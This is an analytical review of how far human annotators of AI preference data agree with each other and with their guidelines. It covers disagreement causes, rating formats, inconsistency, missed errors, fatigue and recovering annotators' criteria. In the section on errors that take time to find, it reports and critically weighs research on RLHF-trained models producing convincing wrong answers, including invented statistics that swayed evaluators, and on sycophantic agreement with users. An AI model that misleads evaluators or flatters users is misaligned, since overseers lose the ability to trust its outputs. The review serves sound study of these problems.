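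Few teams publish both how often their annotators agree with each other and how often they match more experienced annotators. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favor their own outputs, used an in-house team trained on its guidelines, and three people rated each response. On a sample of 210 responses, the team matched the ratings of more experienced annotators 91% of the time on average. Across the whole dataset, all three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time. If each had been right 91% of the time, with independent mistakes and only two possible ratings, all three would have agreed about 75% of the time. The actual rate was higher, which may mean that they tended to make mistakes on the same responses. The comparison is rough, though, because the 91% is an average over several rating dimensions.

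Kappa can also be very low when annotators agree on almost every item. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when an assistant should use what it knows of a user's preferences, two annotators checked the construction of 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Kappa is still 0, because an annotator who accepts everything would agree by chance 99.5% of the time with one who accepts 99.5% of items. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one answer dominates. On these data it would be above 0.99.

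Neither number shows whether the annotators would recognize a bad pair, since they had at most one to find. Guidelines often contain rules for rare cases, such as medical questions, and a high overall agreement rate is weak evidence that annotators follow those rules. A company would have to measure agreement on the rare cases separately.

A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, although researchers sometimes also treat agreement between annotators as the best score a model could achieve. In the example above, a model that always made the required choice would match each careful annotator 85% of the time, while those annotators would match each other only 74.5% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts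 agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper calls a practical upper bound for models trained on the labels. Its own model's accuracy of 65.7% is close to that bound, but the arithmetic from the example gives a limit of about 83%, so the model may have had much more to learn than the paper suggests.

In that study, Fleiss' kappa varied by topic, from 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology to 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. The experts agreed more on topics where they could check claims than on topics where taste matters, which suggests that at least some of their disagreement wasn't due to carelessness.

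### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied response pairs on which annotators disagreed. They used two datasets that had kept individual labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the higher-scoring response as preferred. They also restored the HelpSteer2 annotations that NVIDIA had left out of its public release because of high disagreement.

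A pair of responses counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless all of them had recorded ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators considered one response significantly better while others considered the other significantly better. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

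To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset for these causes. A pair could have several causes, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
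| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server and the other displayed a server's command prompt, both of which are reasonable readings of the request. In an example about verbosity, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Annotators as a group often lean toward longer responses, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals frequently disagreed about how much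 detail they wanted.

The researchers say that factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and that treating it as random noise is a mistake. The first claim seems sound, although the samples were small and the coders agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa was about 0.59 on both datasets).

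The second claim depends on the guidelines. The coders identified how the responses differed, but annotators can disagree over length for good reasons or bad ones. If the guidelines don't mention length, two annotators who want different amounts of detail can both be right. But NVIDIA's 2025 guidelines say that length should normally have no direct effect, so an annotator who chose a less helpful answer because it was longer has departed from them, even if the preference was sincere. If a company finds that style caused a disagreement, it knows which rule to look at, but it can't conclude from this that the guidelines allowed both choices.

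Errors, a similar case, contributed to 14% of disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. Zhang and colleagues note that annotators may overlook an error or disagree about how much it matters. Overlooking an error is a mistake, but annotators may have discretion over how much weight to give it.

### The same responses in a different format

Disagreement could also come from the way the company asks the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. In one format, annotators rated each response on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and chose the better one or said they had no preference. The same two annotators labeled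 each pair in both formats, at different times and in a new order. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions generic and didn't define "quality", so the study measures disagreement between people who had almost no rules to follow.

The study found no evidence for the assumption, often made by developers, that choosing between two responses is easier and gives more reliable data than rating them one by one. When the researchers converted ratings into preferences, two annotators agreed on 54% of pairs, compared with 59% when annotators chose directly. Weighted kappa was 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for choices.

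An annotator's own ratings and direct choices agreed on only 60% of pairs, about as often as two different people agreed when they used the same format. Most mismatches involved "no preference" in one format, but annotators reversed their preference on 12% of pairs. Weighted kappa, which penalizes reversals most, was 0.50 between an annotator's answers in the two formats, so people agreed with themselves somewhat more than with others.

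The pairs that divided annotators also changed with the format. The researchers called a pair ambiguous if the two annotators' scores were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous pairs in the two formats was only 0.25, where 1 would mean that the same pairs were ambiguous in both. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few pairs are ambiguous in themselves and that disagreement depends more on how the task is set up. Their evidence for the second claim is weaker. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of roughly 0.10 to 0.15, so 0.25 is low but not negligible. No one repeated the task in the same format either, so it's hard to know how much of the change came from the format and how much from people answering differently on another day.

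An older study had reported an even larger mismatch. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for the same 500 pairs, and found that the two gave different verdicts in about 59% of cases. This sounds as if the format decides most labels, but ties account for most of it:

| Higher rating | Chosen directly: response 1 | Chosen directly: response 2 | Chosen directly: equal |
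|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 13.1% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Response 2 | 6.4% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Equal | 12.4% | 15.1% | 13.3% |

The two formats gave opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, close to the 12% in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study. Among pairs where both formats produced a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time. These disagreements were more common when the responses were close in quality.

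Bansal and colleagues used 13 annotators for ratings and 13 others for comparisons, so their figures mix the effect of the format with differences between people. Still, the annotators' explanations suggest that the format affects which criteria people use. In one case, the annotators who compared two responses liked one for its density and found the other dull. Those who rated the responses separately marked the dense one down heavily for its density and for not following the instructions. If the guidelines put following instructions first, the comparison format produced the departure from them.

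Dsouza and Kovatchev also had language models label the data, and these AI annotators tended to agree with one another more than people did. *TaP* (2025), which presents an automated way to produce preference data, found the same on 300 prompts, with over 90% agreement among AI annotators and nearly 80% among people. Models may apply the criteria more accurately, or they may share habits because they were trained on similar data. Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect bias and a lack of diversity. We can't tell which explanation is right from agreement alone, just as we couldn't tell from it that two annotators always chose the longer response.

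As with HelpSteer2, discarding disagreements raised agreement. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the ambiguous pairs, about 13% of the total in the choice format, weighted kappa for scored preferences rose from 0.43 to 0.72. They describe the remaining data as high quality, but it still contains every pair on which both annotators made the same mistake.

### One person, asked twice

When two annotators disagree, at least one of them may have had no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is common in preference data. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. He called these answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking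 ignorant.

Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' responses on a range from non-attitudes, which carry no information about what the person values, to genuine preferences, which stay fairly stable over time and across wordings. Constructed preferences fall in between. People put these together on the spot from the considerations that come to mind, so they carry some information but may change with the wording or the day. The researchers add a separate category for measurement artifacts, such as a high rating from someone who didn't read the response.

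Some of the evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" (a greeting and an offer of help) three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The researchers consider the first case a non-attitude, since it's hard to imagine a preference that would produce those scores. They classify the second as a constructed preference, because a reader could see the answer as either balanced or evasive.

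They classified 44 such cases and judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled view. These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points. Their broader estimate, that 20% of similar PRISM items received inconsistent scores, is also hard to interpret. In about half of those 136 inconsistent cases, the responses weren't identical, so they may have deserved different scores. And since people rated responses during conversations, even identical ones may have come up in different contexts.

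The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. It includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to make the same request in different words. An annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another request for essentially the same thing. A company whose guidelines define harm by what a response would enable should treat at least one of those ratings as a departure from the guidelines.

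Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50 for harm. Compared with drawing from all annotators, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain which of these counts the 18.6% represents, or whether it combines them.

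More importantly, "inconsistent" has a different meaning here, because the test didn't use repeated ratings. The researchers sorted prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme compared with random sets of that person's ratings. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates a question about the warning signs of self-harm 10 and a request for methods 95 will look less consistent than someone who rates both 90, although the first person has drawn a sensible distinction.

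The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data toward permissiveness. The difference may instead arise because some annotators treat whole themes as dangerous while others judge case by case. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of annotators matters when only five people vote, but not that the more consistent annotators were right. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

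A cleaner test is to show the same people the same pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten participants. They compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, with one answer in each pair written with access to personal details about them. Three days later, with their first choices hidden, they chose the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called a response "much" better and 59% where they had called it "slightly" better. Stronger preferences would be expected to be more stable, but with so few comparisons the gap could be chance.

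If this figure is typical, disagreement between annotators may reflect each person's inconsistency rather than different preferences. A person who chooses their usual favorite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give the same answer twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people with identical preferences and the same inconsistency would also agree only 68% of the time. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, so inconsistency on this scale could account for all of their disagreement. This is only a possibility, because the tasks were different.

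Conversely, annotators can be consistent with themselves but disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. But agreement between annotators was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Alpha is a relative of kappa that suits rating scales and missing labels, and it equals 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). Being within one point on a five-point scale is a lenient test, but the annotators seem more likely to have had steady, different ideas of what "similar" means than to have been guessing.

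### Separating error, difference and shared departure

Asking the same annotator a question again and comparing different annotators' answers provide different information, and together they narrow down the cause of a disagreement. The table shows the pattern each cause would produce on its own.

| Cause | Same person, asked again | Different people | Match with the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
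| Random error | Low | Low | Low |
| Legitimate difference | High | Low | No required answer |
| One person's steady misreading | High | Low | Low for that person |
| Shared departure | High | High | Low |
| Accurate use of the guidelines | High | High | High |

Low agreement between annotators doesn't show whether they made random errors or legitimately differed, because both lower agreement. Having each annotator rate the same items twice can separate the two causes. If annotators agree with themselves much more than with each other, they hold different views or read the guidelines differently. If they agree with themselves about as often as with each other, there is little evidence of anything beyond random error.

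Having annotators rate the same item again can't show whether the guidelines allow their interpretation, even if it stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could pass every consistency check. Someone has to read the guidelines to see whether they define the word. If they do, at least some of these annotators are departing from them, and if they don't, the guidelines are the problem.

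Departures that annotators share are even harder to detect, because they produce the same high agreement as good work. No statistic computed from the annotators' labels alone will expose them. Detecting them requires a comparison with what the rules require, such as the arbitrariness rate that Buyl and colleagues measured, or other outside evidence about the responses.

Misjudging the cause of low agreement can harm annotators as well as the data. Harvey and colleagues distinguish errors, where annotators don't follow the instructions, from four other problems: ambiguous instructions, items with too little information, judgments that depend on personal values, and the wrong annotators for the task. They cite research on managers who treated all low agreement as error and rejected the work of large numbers of annotators without paying them. If the instructions were ambiguous, replacing the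 annotators would not have fixed the problem.

Repeats are useful but rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, which found that only 56 reported measuring whether annotators agreed with themselves. Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. On a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250.

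They also suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one person's consistency, which seems optimistic. With 20 repeats and a true consistency rate of 68%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. That might be enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank ordinary annotators reliably. Pooling the repeats across a whole team gives a much more precise figure, and a company needs the team's figure to decide whether annotators disagree because they are inconsistent or because they read the guidelines differently.

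## Why annotators depart from their instructions

A company that finds its annotators departing from the guidelines needs to know why, because a fix for one cause can fail to help with another. For example, clearer wording won't help annotators who have two minutes to check a page of facts, and giving them more time won't resolve contradictions in the guidelines. Experiments show fairly convincingly that annotators miss errors that are slow or difficult to check. Evidence about working conditions comes mostly from journalism, and hardly anyone has measured how tiredness or distress affects preference labels.

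### Guidelines that change or contradict themselves

Guidelines can change substantially while people are using them. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the later order was "what we really care about". They had put it off because it required deciding when the model should refuse a request. Risks differ between applications, and a model that had learned to refuse might also refuse innocent requests.

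The same team of about 40 contractors did both jobs. An annotator who kept rewarding helpfulness out of habit would have departed from the new guidelines. Nobody reported how often this happened.

The researchers also replaced a question that was too vague to answer well. Annotators had at first marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", which required them to guess how someone might use it. The new questions were narrower, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

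Even the published instructions are inconsistent in places. For a test of toxic language, annotators judged several possible continuations of the same sentence. The instructions tell them to rate continuity, or how naturally an output follows on, from 0 to 2, but then define a scale on which 1 is "not at all plausible", 4 is somewhat plausible and 7 is excellent. They later tell annotators to rank plausible outputs mainly by toxicity, and give a continuity score of 2 as an example of a plausible output. Someone probably wrote that passage for a three-point scale and forgot to update it. An annotator who took it literally would rank a polite but almost nonsensical continuation above a fluent one that was slightly ruder. To do what the researchers presumably wanted, an annotator would have to depart from the text.

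Prompts can be unclear too. Annotators marked 7.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as ambiguous. The researchers had asked them to try to work out what the user wanted, and to skip a prompt only if the task was very unclear.

Ouyang's team also hired a separate group of contractors who took no screening test and produced no training labels. These contractors agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the main group. The changing guidelines may have lowered the main group's agreement, but this is only a guess, since the two groups may also have judged different outputs. The best experimental evidence that vague wording matters is still the hate-speech study by Röttger and colleagues, in which a short definition did not raise agreement.

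### Errors that take time to find

Annotators also depart from guidelines that are clear. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone or difficult language would make people miss factual errors in chatbot responses. They asked crowdworkers to mark the errors and told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

The researchers had language models answer how-to questions, write product descriptions and summarize news articles. They varied the style with an instruction that the crowdworkers couldn't see. Depending on the version, it told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. The crowdworkers judged 1,500 outputs. Since a change of style might also change the true number of errors, the researchers checked 300 of the outputs themselves.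 The table gives the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style of response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors in twice as many assertive responses as hesitant ones, but the crowdworkers reported errors in less than a third as many. Even if every error they reported was real, the crowdworkers caught only about 9% of the errors in assertive responses, compared with 57% in hesitant ones. These percentages are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 responses per style, so the error rates they found could be off by ten points either way, and because they knew what they were hoping to find. Complex language had little effect on what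 the crowdworkers reported.

The crowdworkers missed most errors even in responses whose tone had not been altered, and the way they were paid may have contributed. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which works out at under three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read a prompt, which might include a whole news article, and check two responses for seven kinds of error. Anyone who looked up every fact would have earned far less per hour. In an earlier round of the study, crowdworkers agreed closely on whether a response was a refusal, which is obvious at a glance (Gwet's AC1 was 0.94), and much less on whether it contained a factual error (0.64).

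Hosking and colleagues asked other crowdworkers to rate overall quality by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered these ratings the most, and factual errors much less. Ratings also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive. Because the crowdworkers were free to choose their criteria, these ratings don't depart from the instructions, but they suggest what annotators will reward when guidelines leave the overall verdict to them.

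Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether crowdworkers prefer truthful responses when they can't look up facts online. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each misconception, five crowdworkers compared a response that corrected the user and explained the mistake with one that agreed with the user. The researchers had picked the agreeing response from 4,096 candidates, using a model that predicts human preferences, to make it as convincing as possible. The crowdworkers generally preferred the truthful response, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

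The crowdworkers in this experiment weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so the agreeing responses didn't flatter them, although people often cite the experiment as evidence that annotators like flattery. Those who chose the agreeing response had probably found a false argument persuasive. Better evidence comes from the same paper's analysis of 15,000 of Anthropic's preference labels, because Anthropic's annotators were judging replies to their own messages. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response they chose. But the effect was modest. No single feature changed the probability that annotators preferred a response by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that probability.

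Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people the evidence they needed but little time to use it. They hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was right. The evaluators saw the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In another task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, including $3 instead of $1.50 for each reading question.

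The researchers compared verdicts on outputs from before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they tried one reward model built for that task and another built from general chatbot preferences.

| Task | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
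| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators judged its answers less accurately than chance. They put in no less effort than before. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Some of the trained model's arguments included invented statistics, which one evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing.

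The comparison before and after training now looks unreliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the passages so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model was never given the passage, so training could reward an argument only for how it sounded. After they fixed these problems for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model, training raised the accuracy of the answers from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human part of the study.

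This is a serious objection to the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it weakens the evidence about annotators much less. Before RLHF began, evaluators who had an incentive to be right accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs, and flaws in the reinforcement learning can't explain those figures. People working without a time limit produced the answer key for the reading task, so careful readers could get the answers right. But Wen and colleagues didn't give any of their own evaluators more time, so nobody knows how much of the error rate was due to the time limit.

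### Padding, flattery and lists

If annotators simply liked surface cues, they would prefer responses with those cues even when nothing else differed. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by having GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and their majority vote determined which response was preferred.

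People chose the version with the exaggerated cue only about half the time, and across the five features their choices correlated slightly negatively with the cue (−0.12 on average). Lists were the exception. The study's automated judges chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, which implies that people chose the list in roughly three-quarters of cases or more. Annotators also favored lists in existing training data, picking the response with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it.

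These results are easier to square with the earlier experiments than they first appear. Someone who sees the same content twice, once with padding, can easily tell that the extra words add nothing. Most pairs of responses differ in many ways at once, and a long or confident answer may well be the better one. The annotator has to rely on the cue only if judging the substance would take too much time or knowledge. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, an assertive tone hid factual errors but had no significant effect on how often crowdworkers noticed contradictions or irrelevant material, which they could find without leaving the page. (It did make them miss more repetition, which doesn't fit this explanation.)

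*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used a statistical method to find the 100 preference labels that looked most affected by a bias toward length, and another 100 that looked most affected by sycophancy. People who hadn't seen the original labels then judged the pairs again. They disagreed with 47 of the labels flagged for length and 55 of those flagged for sycophancy, compared with 13 and 33 in random samples of 100. In the length group, the original annotators had often chosen a response with factual errors over a more accurate one. The method deliberately picked extreme cases, so the results don't show how common such labels are, and some of the judges were the researchers themselves. But the results fit the idea that annotators favor longer responses when accuracy is hard to check.

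A preference for agreement isn't always a mistake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of preference data and found that the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate. If a user is right, an annotator who rewards a response for saying so has followed any sensible guidelines. Together, the newer studies suggest that the claim that annotators like flattery is too strong, and that more of the departures occur because responses are hard to check.

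### Pay, time and monitoring

Annotators decide how carefully to work partly by how much effort it takes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed labels that an AI system had suggested. They showed a weak tendency to report too few errors, which saved them the work of correcting the labels. Those with less favorable attitudes to AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, though more than half of the annotators didn't answer the survey on attitudes.

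In one study, offering extra pay to the top performers made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Wen and colleagues also paid more for correct verdicts and still found high error rates, although they had no comparison group without the bonus. A bonus may help only when annotators know how to do better and have time to do it. Neither study tested a bonus together with more time.

Some annotators use AI to do the work instead of judging the responses themselves. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. Cox spoke to three contractors on these projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people, according to an internal document. One admitted to using AI, saying they had needed "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job. They shared what they presented as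 their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

The documents also say that some contractors review others' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and unusually fast work. Reviewers may not use AI-detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable, or tell annotators which signs made them suspicious. Most of these signs concern written comments, so an annotator who asks a chatbot which response is better but writes the explanation personally would be hard to catch. Someone who naturally writes in a repetitive style could also be suspected.

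Annotators who use a chatbot to label break the rules of the job, but their labels don't necessarily depart from the guidelines. A chatbot might apply the guidelines more accurately than a bored contractor would. The company still loses the human judgment it paid for, and the labels may reflect the chatbot's tendencies.

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about either choosing at random without paying attention or purposely picking the worst output. Cox doesn't report that the contractor did this on an OpenAI project.

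A few anonymous accounts can show that something happens, but not how often. The documents and Mercor's statement support the reports that contractors use AI and that companies dismiss them for it. One contractor's remark that people use AI "all the time" is an impression, and people who talk to a reporter about their employer may not be typical. The claim of sabotage comes from only one person.

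Rare sabotage makes little difference to the labels as a whole. Suppose that ordinary annotators make the required choice 85% of the time. If 2% of the labels come from people choosing at random, overall adherence falls to 84.3%. If that 2% instead comes from people who try to pick the worse response and recognize it 85% of the time, adherence falls to 83.6%. Random choices would become a real problem if they made up 20% of all labels, which would lower adherence to 78%.

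Companies can catch some careless work with attention checks, but not the more common problem of annotators who pay attention and still miss errors. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments, or about 16%, for reasons that ranged from incomplete response pairs to failed attention checks. Hosking and colleagues used a stricter test, in which one of the two responses belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated the misplaced response lower over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention, but a similar group of crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors.

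### Tiredness and distress

An annotator who follows the guidelines at the start of the day may stop doing so later. If tired annotators just make more random mistakes, the mistakes will partly cancel out over a large dataset, but if something pushes many annotators in the same direction, collecting more labels won't remove the resulting bias.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, are concerned with a shared push of this kind. They suggest that annotators who read distressing material for long periods may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Their model of the effect is simple. Let p be the probability that annotators in their normal state prefer the comforting response, f the fraction of labels that annotators produce under strain, and δ the change in the probability caused by strain. Then:

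observed preference = p + f × δ

Suppose annotators would otherwise choose a response 50% of the time. If strain affects 20% of labels and raises that probability by 15 percentage points in those labels, the response will win 53% of the time overall. Collecting more labels would only make the 53% estimate more precise.

Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If annotators work in groups of n and their judgments have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of independent annotators is the total number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For example, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 48 independent annotators.

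These values are all illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and ways to test it, and say they have no direct evidence of the effect in preference labeling. Most of what they cite about psychological strain comes from content moderation, where workers look at violent or abusive material all day. Their most direct prediction is that annotators' preference for validating responses grows as they see more distressing content. Testing it would require records that only the companies and their vendors have.

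The pilot study they outline would instead measure the emotional tone of three versions of an open language model, taken from successive stages of its training. Even a clear difference between the versions couldn't show that strain on annotators had caused it. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons used in one of those stages, so the annotators' state could have affected those ratings only indirectly, through GPT-4o's own training.

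The evidence on ordinary fatigue is slightly more extensive, but mostly weak. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 to 1.5 labels in the first batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh. Agreement fell most steeply in the later batches, where two of the annotators also produced more runs of five or more identical labels.

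The researchers took this as a sign that annotators were labeling automatically. The later batches may also have contained a less even mix of texts. If 60% of texts deserve one label and the rest split equally between two others, a careful annotator will average runs of about 1.8 identical labels. The drop in agreement makes fatigue more plausible, but a study of three people labeling sentiment is weak evidence about preference labels.

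*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) did look at preference labeling. It compared three ways of recording a choice, with five annotators using each, and reports that quality declined less over long sessions with its own method than with the others. With groups this small, one annotator with unusual stamina could produce much of the difference. Annotators who simply chose between two responses averaged 45 seconds per example, which again leaves little time for checking facts.

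A company could cheaply test whether annotators' labels change over a session or after distressing material. It could show them the same ordinary pairs of outputs early and late in a session, and after distressing or neutral material, with the order chosen at random. Without random order, a change in the labels may only reflect a change in the prompts.

### Overall impressions and separate criteria

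Even alert annotators with clear guidelines may judge a response as a whole before they consider the criteria. Hosking and colleagues found signs of this in their test with misplaced responses. Pairing a response with the wrong prompt makes it irrelevant but doesn't change whether its facts are true. The researchers told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the prompt, but the crowdworkers still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced responses. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an opinion of a response and then find faults to match it.

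The order of the questions also affects ratings. People who had just checked a response for errors gave it quality ratings more closely related to those errors than people who hadn't. A company can therefore influence the overall rating by choosing what annotators look at first.

Teachers and examiners have faced the same difficulty for much longer. In a 2002 study of an English test used in Australian immigration decisions, Lumley asked four trained and experienced graders to think aloud as they scored essays against a written scale. They tried to stay close to the scale, but its wording didn't cover everything they saw, and much of their work was reconciling it with their strong overall impression from the first reading. Lumley concluded that graders could still score consistently with good training and extra guidance for difficult cases.

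Lumley's graders had more training than most annotators get, and they were scoring essays on a single test, whereas annotators apply their guidelines to outputs as varied as poems and computer code. If annotators choose a favorite and then fit the criteria to it, their separate scores for accuracy or relevance will partly repeat that overall preference.

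## Recovering the criteria annotators actually used

If a company can't rely on annotators' separate scores to show what drove their choices, it can look for features that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones and compare those features with the guidelines. Psychologists have studied human judges this way since at least 1960. Newer methods use language models to find the features, so researchers don't have to guess them in advance.

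### Fitting weights to choices

Psychologists recover the criteria behind a person's judgments with a method called policy capturing, or judgment analysis. ("Policy" here means a person's way of judging, not a language model.) Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe it as a way to identify the consistent policy behind someone's inconsistent judgments. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, an early example, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks using 11 factors from standard financial reports, then worked out how much each factor affected each broker's ratings.

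When people choose between two responses instead of rating them, the usual tool is logistic regression:

P(y1 preferred) = sigmoid(b0 + b1 × d1 + b2 × d2 + … + bk × dk)

Each d is the difference between the two responses on one feature, such as how many more factual errors y1 contains than y2. Each b is the weight that best fits the annotators' choices, and b0 measures any tendency to choose the response shown first. A reward model predicts choices with the same sigmoid, but its scores don't come from a short list of named features.

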